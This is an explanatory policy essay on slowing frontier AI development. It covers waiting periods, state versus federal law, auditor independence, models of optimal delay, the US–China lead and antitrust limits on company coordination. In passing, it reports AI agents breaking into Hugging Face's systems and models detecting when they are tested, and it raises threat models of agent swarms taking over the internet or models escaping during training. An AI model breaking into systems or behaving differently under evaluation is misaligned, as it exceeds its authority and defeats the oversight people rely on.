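A waiting period limits how many steps a developer can take, but not how large each step is. A developer could also avoid waiting by making a series of small improvements, none of which produces a model that counts as significantly more capable. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh. That exception is sensible, but somebody has to make sure that research labelled as safety work does not also make the next model more capable.

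OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They called for shared limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they proposed neither a waiting period nor any role for government.

### Who may overrule the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling).

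Supporters of a ceiling reasonably object that the strictest state can in practice make rules for the whole country, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. About seven in eight Americans live outside California and have no vote there. Following fifty different sets of rules would also be expensive. New York's decision to copy most of California's law weakens this second argument when applied to frontier safety, but states differ more on other uses of AI.

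In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for years. That December, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order cannot repeal state laws, so he still needs Congress or the courts. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it.

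Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety but would let Congress override the states on more ordinary matters, such as labels for AI-generated content. Anthropic's June proposal, by contrast, would let a sufficiently strong federal law replace state rules only on the safety functions it covers, leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states.

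In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several states elected governors who favoured tougher rules on data centres. The Republican leaders who lost the House had opposed new safety laws. Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe, and warned that a moratorium would help China. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible.

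Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The obvious bargain would give Trump some preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Whether that would make AI safer depends on which state laws Congress preempted and how strong the federal duties were.

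### Whether law is too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the speed of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code that big AI companies use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later.

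But even a slow legislature can give an agency the power to act quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded most of that model in the United States the next day. It needed no new law because Congress had given it emergency powers decades earlier. An AI regulator with similar powers could act within days. But Congress would have to grant those powers before it knew exactly what might go wrong, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

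Rules also become outdated as algorithms improve. If improvement continues at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the Californian threshold and only just above the European one. A year later it would fall below both. The rules would still cover frontier developers, because they keep using more compute, but a developer behind the frontier could then build today's most dangerous model without triggering either threshold. European officials can update their threshold without a new law, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

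Rules that depend on measured capability would last longer than rules that depend on compute. A law could require certain safeguards as soon as a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research, however little compute it used. If that happened sooner than lawmakers expected, the duty would begin sooner too. Companies already use such triggers, and Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. But capability is harder to measure than compute. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a company that wants to avoid the safeguards may not test thoroughly for the capability that triggers them.

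### Whether officials know enough

An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on the companies it oversees, because they pay experts far more than governments do and know their own models best. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing in this way when it let the company's employees do much of the work of certifying an earlier version of the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved.

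Governments can hire some experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A regulator can also license outside testers, as Amodei proposes, but it matters who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their work. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

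The White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors, just as factories in Gujarat once chose theirs. A federal law could fix this by having the regulator assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. There may be too few qualified auditors for this, however, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or might want to.

### Whether rules protect the biggest companies

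Many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If a safety law costs $20 million a year to follow, that is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.03% for one with $60 billion. This has happened with other technology laws. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new releases fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues. Some of those apps presumably deserved to go, but the economists estimated that the missing new apps cut the value consumers got from the app market by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

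California and New York deal with this by applying their strictest rules only to developers with revenue above $500 million. That protects start-ups, but it exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and doing so will become easier as algorithms improve. A rule based on capability would cover that company too. Most start-ups could comply at little expense if a quick first test can show that their models are far from the danger level, and only the few whose models come close have to pay for a full examination.

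## The argument for slowing down, and the arguments against

A licence to train or a waiting period is worth having only if slowing AI development would do more good than harm. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. The next generations of AI may bring a risk of catastrophe.
2. Safety research and institutions need more time than the current pace allows.
3. People would use the extra time well.
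4. The delay would cost less than the risk it removes.
5. Slowing down would not create a larger danger.

The argument first reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that year.

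In October 2025 the institute published a shorter but far more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. By September 2026 some people building the technology also wanted a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

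### How dangerous the next systems might be

Amodei's main evidence for the first premise is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which did little damage. But he argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Critics reasonably object that these researchers have no record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. That means their estimates could be too low as well as too high, so the objection doesn't show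 that the risk is small.

### How much AI is speeding up its own development

The case for acting soon depends on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

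Research speeds up less than these figures might suggest. If agents did half the work instantly, people would still need as long as before for the other half, so research would go at most twice as fast. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI maintains that people are still central to AI development, though some of its researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents.

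A second set of figures, which Pachocki published in November, looks more dramatic. It gives the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. A model that gives the right word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

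*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

The jump may have a more mundane explanation. The online commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was using a lot of idle compute to work through a backlog of mostly ordinary human research.

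Another commenter's post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at an index that combines many capability tests and found that the pace of progress doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Both speed-ups may have come from training models to reason at length, which Anthropic did later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that reasoning models seemed to drive the speed-up in three of the four measures it examined.

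Loss is also an incomplete measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

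OpenAI's loss should soon go back to falling slowly if a backlog explains the jump, but keep falling fast if AI-assisted research explains it. Nine months of data from one company are too little to tell which explanation is right. The doubling in completed two-to-four-hour tasks is better evidence, because it measures the work that agents do, and it took only seven months.

### Whether safety research needs calendar time

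Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, gives the simplest case for the second premise. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he says safe development depends on three things: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Making each generation of AI safe takes time. If developers always build the next one before finishing that work, they will eventually build one they cannot control.

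An optimist can answer that AI speeds up safety research as well. Suppose developers will build the next generation of AI in 12 months, but learning to control it would take 24. They would need a 12-month pause. If AI makes both development and safety research four times as fast, they take 3 and 6 months, and the pause shrinks to 3 months. It disappears only if AI speeds up safety research more than development. If safety research became eight times as fast and development four times as fast, both would take 3 months.

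Some of the work will not go faster, however. Legislatures still have to debate bills, and outside evaluators still have to decide whether to believe a model's answers. The evaluators' work may even be slowing down, because METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

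### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for it. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

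This is a good argument about alignment research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give governments time to set up regulators, auditing and liability rules. They could have done that work before any model was able to deceive people. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal law on frontier safety, and a pause in 2023 might have given Congress a head start. It might also have achieved nothing, since legislators rarely act on a danger they have not yet seen.

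Amodei's reasoning could also justify never slowing down. Next year's models will be better to study than this year's, so a developer can always say that the useful time to slow down comes later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts lists a version of this argument among common objections. It holds that if safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, developers should get as close to that point as possible and then stop. To do that, they would need to know how close they are to dangerous AI.

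Companies might not use a pause to work on safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to make them do so, with a temporary halt to capability improvements as a stopgap, followed by rules on how each developer uses its compute. For example, developers might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares, and they would face the familiar problem of deciding which research counts as safety.

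### A worked model of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each week of delay would mean around a million preventable deaths. People who favour speed are right to stress this, and a simple model shows how to weigh those deaths against the risk.

Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and t the number of years that developers wait before launching it. The value of launching is

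(1 − p) × exp(−0.02t)

The first part is the chance that the launch goes well. The second is the share of the benefit left after waiting. It shrinks by 2% a year because some people die before they can benefit, some other disaster may come first, and most people would rather have good things sooner. Suppose that p starts at 0.2 and safety research reduces it continuously at a rate of 30% a year, so that p = 0.2 × exp(−0.3t).

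Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the loss of benefit:

0.3 × p > 0.02 × (1 − p)

The two sides are equal when p is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 6%. It takes about 3.9 years for p to reach that level. Launching then is worth 0.87, compared with 0.80 for launching immediately. Delays of more than about 10.8 years are worse than no delay.

If the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by only 2% a year, the first year of waiting would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk but give up 1.6 points of benefit, so no delay is worthwhile. At that starting risk, waiting makes sense only if safety research reduces the risk by more than 8% a year.

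The answer also depends on what a year of waiting costs. Carlsmith uses two lower figures: 0.75%, roughly the share of people who die each year, and 0.1%, his estimate of the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. With the same starting risk of 20%, the best delays are:

| Yearly cost of waiting | Risk falls 30% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 2% a year |
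|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 years | 1.8 years | None |
| 0.75% | 7.0 years | 10.5 years | None |
| 0.1% | 13.7 years | 30 years | 72 years |

The bottom row suits someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future. On that view, deaths during the wait are a terrible loss, but they barely change the value of all the generations that could follow. The top row is closer to the interests of people alive now. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about how much future generations count, which better forecasts would not resolve.

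Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and thinks safety research could easily do that for at least a few years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that a person or company that cares mostly about its own survival has less time to wait than humanity does, and will accept a larger risk than is best for everyone.

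The most important number in the premise, how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, is also the weakest. Nobody has measured it, and 30% a year is only an assumption. The starting risk matters too. If waiting brings a 2% annual loss and risk falls 30% a year, delay isn't worthwhile in the model when today's risk is below 6%. The median researcher in one version of the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 5%. With Carlsmith's 0.75% annual loss instead of 2%, the same 5% risk would justify waiting about 2.4 years.

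### What economists and Bostrom conclude about pace

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how long to use it before stopping for good. Because the growth rate is ten times the extinction risk, another year of AI is worthwhile until people value a year of life at more than ten times their annual consumption. Jones assumes the ratio is about six today.

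How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of income brings the same gain in wellbeing, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year and society runs AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, as many economists think it does, society stops running AI after about four and a half years, 57% richer and having accepted a risk of about 4%. But when Jones assumes that AI can also lengthen people's lives, they accept far more risk, because AI then reduces one threat to their lives while adding another.

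In Jones's basic example, the yearly risk never falls, so stopping is the only precaution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, instead models a society that learns about the risk over time. In the model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may cause a disaster, and an industry that has adopted it cannot always switch back. As years pass without a disaster, everyone becomes more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

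Their result supports limits on where businesses use AI more directly than it supports limits on training. A hospital can wait to see how AI works in offices before adopting it, but that delay does not reduce the danger that a model escapes during training.

Bostrom defends the most impatient position of the three, although he has warned of AI catastrophe for decades. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing surgery isn't safe, because the patient will die of the disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as

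(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he mostly recommends delays of a few months or years. He expects safety work to progress fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore advises reaching that stage quickly and then deploying slowly, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the elderly, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority should move faster still.

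Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Others objected that people would quote the calculation as a reason for speed even though it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied, in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered. Leaving out future people is an enormous omission, as the last row of the table shows. Still, most governments give far more weight to living voters than to people who may exist in a thousand years, so his calculation may be closer to how they will decide.

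### How slowing down could backfire

A pause in training frontier models can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, which researchers call an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, a dollar will buy 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. After two years, the same budget would buy about 20 times as much. The first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it, and society would have had no intermediate models to adjust to.

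The total jump would be no bigger than two ordinary years of progress, but it would come in one step, so developers could not learn from the smaller failures of intermediate models. The obvious remedy is to let progress resume in stages. Carlsmith rejects the idea of a single pause that either solves the problem or doesn't, and would prefer limits that apply again at each new level of capability. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also argues that one long pause may not provide extra time when it matters most. He suggests adjustable limits on the compute used for AI research and a tax on deploying AI above certain levels of capability.

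A slowdown could also frighten investors. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard University, calculated that spending on computers and software accounted for about 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although he thought other industries would have contributed some of that growth without the AI boom. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to future spending, expecting demand to keep growing. If a pause convinced investors that the expected profits would never come, many AI companies could fail, and their safety researchers would lose their jobs too.

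A sudden and indefinite halt might well do this, but pacing need not, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Under the compute shares that the AI Futures Project suggests, they would have to devote most of their chips to paying customers. A serious accident might scare investors more than a planned delay would, and some AI enthusiasts favour pacing for that kind of reason. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower AI development is smoother, and that smoother development is faster.

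Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later. It might exempt the military, so that AI development moves out of public view, or last so long that nobody gets the benefits of AI. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit those who warned of danger if no catastrophe followed. Something like this has already happened to the 2023 letter, which opponents of regulation often cite as a false alarm.

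Carlsmith worries most that restraint could give up ground to authoritarian rivals and that enforcing it could concentrate power in very few hands. The first risk depends on whether those rivals would agree to slow down too. Neither worry is an argument against every kind of slowdown. A decades-long global ban would probably need a world authority to enforce it, but a six-week delay by one company would not.

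### Building the brakes before using them

People can doubt that AI should slow down today and still want to be able to slow it down later. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and distinguishes it from using them. The brakes would include legal powers to halt a training run, ways to track large collections of chips, and evaluators who could tell when to stop. The 1,200 AI employees who petitioned the American government in July 2026 were asking for this. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, because they may not have time once they know what rules they need.

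An example shows why the option can be worth more than either going ahead or pausing now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next system is dangerous and would cause a loss of 100 if released. A pause costs 5 and prevents the loss, and building the brakes costs 1. The expected costs are:

- Going ahead regardless: 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- Pausing now: 5.
- Building the brakes and pausing only if tests reveal the danger: 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

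The third option has by far the lowest expected loss, but only because the example assumes that the tests catch every dangerous system. If they caught a dangerous system half the time, the expected loss would be 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.25, and pausing now would be better. With these numbers, the tests have to catch at least 63% of dangerous systems for the third option to be the best choice.

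So the option argument depends heavily on getting a warning in time and on someone being willing to act on it. Pachocki hopes pretraining loss could help provide the warning. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks that any full scheme would have to make up for. For instance, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing any limit on loss.

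### Whether institutions already slow AI enough

Some sceptics think a deliberate slowdown aims at the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects depends mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its ability on open-ended ones.

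Some historical evidence supports their view. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new machines. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model today also has to retrain its staff, satisfy its insurers and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If such delays already give society decades to adapt, a pause in training adds little. The three researchers would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient, for example by fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

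Their argument is strongest for jobs and economic change, where an AI system has no effect until somebody adopts it. It is weaker for attacks, because a victim doesn't have to adopt the system that harms it. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's agents broke into its computers. The three researchers could answer that better defences would have stopped those agents, and that defences are worth building however fast AI develops. But defenders need time to install them, which is a reason to pace AI development as well as to build resilience.

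### Why some people want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think pacing would only delay the disaster. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding how they work inside, and that methods that work on weak systems may fail on one smarter than its makers. Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive this kind. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which has to work the first time because nobody can reach it for repairs.

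The worked model of delay cannot represent their view fairly because it counts only the benefits of superintelligence, which gives never building it a value of zero. If a successful launch is worth 1 and the world without superintelligence is instead worth 0.3, then launching now at a 20% risk is worth 0.8, far more than a permanent ban. If the risk is 95% and safety research cannot reduce it, launching is worth 0.05 and the ban is clearly better. In Bostrom's own model, too, never launching is best when the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

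Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers. The 2025 statement would also allow it, given scientific consensus and public support. Carlsmith objects that demanding standards this high, such as proof of safety or near-unanimous agreement, neglects the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He also doubts that a strict ban could last for decades, because algorithms would keep improving in places inspectors cannot see, and the compute that escaped control would become steadily more dangerous.

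Supporters of a ban can reply that flexible standards have a poor record. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it became inconvenient, and OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its rules if a rival did. A regulator with a flexible standard would face the same pressure every time a company wanted to train a bigger model. A ban would give companies less to bargain over, though governments would still have to define what it covers.

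The choice between pacing and a ban depends mostly on whether safety methods developed on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Amodei is betting that they will, at least well enough for each generation to help people control the next. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they won't, the experience researchers would gain from an extra year or two with weaker systems would provide very little protection from stronger ones.

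## Slowing down together: agreements among companies and states

A developer that slowed down alone to spend an extra year or two on safety research would fall behind its rivals. Most people in the industry who want a slower pace therefore want companies to slow down together. Several AI companies' chief executives said so publicly in 2026, but their companies have agreed on very little since.

### From the July statement to the September endorsements

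*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier developers, now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know how many others saw a possible need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, that knowledge alone can change what people do. Zhao was more guarded, writing that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

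*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the replies to Amodei's essay, which he published at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

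Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are meant to restrain.

The companies' record on restraint is mixed so far. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators and delayed its next model. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but both decisions followed trouble with its own models. Google and xAI signed the White House accord, but neither is publicly known to have delayed a model in response to Amodei's essay. No company made its delay part of an agreement with a rival.

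The companies had also endorsed pacing without anyone having defined it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows how it would work, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't have, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. He still expects governments to try pacing before long, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

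### Amodei's three steps

Amodei does offer an outline, in which each step needs the consent of more parties:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, so that rivals have a reason to believe its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
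3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic could take the first step by itself, and did. The steps don't have to happen in order, but Amodei sets a limit on the second. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because if they slow down more, Chinese projects whose pace nobody is limiting will pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (quoted in Berkowitz).

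### How long the American lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead by comparing dates. They combine the results of many tests into one score, then find when an American model first matched the score of a new Chinese model. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Sacks had given a similar figure of three to six months in June 2025. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable.

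These figures could be too low. They cover only released models, and American developers have stronger ones in-house. Chinese companies may also train on the answers of American models, which can raise their test scores without giving them the ability to reach the frontier by themselves. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this in February 2026. The estimates also predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress sped up. If American progress has sped up more than Chinese progress since then, the lead has grown.

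In compute, however, Anthropic describes the democracies' lead as substantial. In 2025, Epoch AI surveyed the large AI computing clusters it could identify and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, said that of the factors governments can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools matters most to this gap. This is why Amodei wants to keep restricting sales of both to China. A longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer.

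How much time would a seven-month lead buy? If American developers stopped completely and Chinese ones carried on as before, the lead would be gone in seven months. If the Americans continued at half speed, the gap would close by half a month each month and last for 14 months. In general, the lead lasts for

lead ÷ (1 − speed)

where speed is the fraction of the normal pace. But in those 14 months at half speed, the Americans would make seven months of normal progress, so they would be seven months behind their old schedule. The total delay is always equal to the lead, however they spread it out. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment. On these figures, the democracies can't get that much by themselves without falling behind.

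The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers partly copy American ones, they would have less to copy during an American slowdown and would slow down too, so the delay could exceed the lead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Bauschard is right, democracies could slow down by more than their lead, because falling a few months behind would be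 tolerable. Falling behind would not be tolerable if recursive self-improvement turns a small lead into a large one.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. Suppose four developers plan to release new models in March but agree to wait until September. For six months, customers have fewer models to choose from, and none of the four has to worry about a launch by the others. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output.

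Governments have punished companies for holding back technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, a slowdown in AI is meant to protect the public, but American judges are reluctant to accept that defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court rejected the defence and said that arguments that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress.

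By 21 September, nine days after the endorsements, the companies faced a lawsuit. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the four coordinated to slow AI development. They will need evidence of an agreement, because companies may lawfully make the same decision independently. A few public posts praising an essay are weak evidence of one. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with each other.

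AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration calls "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer structured safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

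Asking for both may be sincere, since a company might want permission to coordinate until the rules arrive. But a broad exemption would be dangerous, because executives who could lawfully meet to discuss how fast to improve their models would also have the chance to discuss prices, or to agree on safety standards that no start-up could afford.

Governments have narrower options:

- The Justice Department can examine a plan in advance and announce whether it intends to sue. This is quick, but it doesn't stop customers from suing.
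- Congress can protect only those agreements that an agency has approved, for a fixed period and with an official at the meetings. The Defense Production Act already gives similar protection to some agreements that companies make at the government's request.
- Congress or a regulator can set the pace itself. The companies then have nothing to agree on and simply obey the law, and they are free to lobby for that law together.

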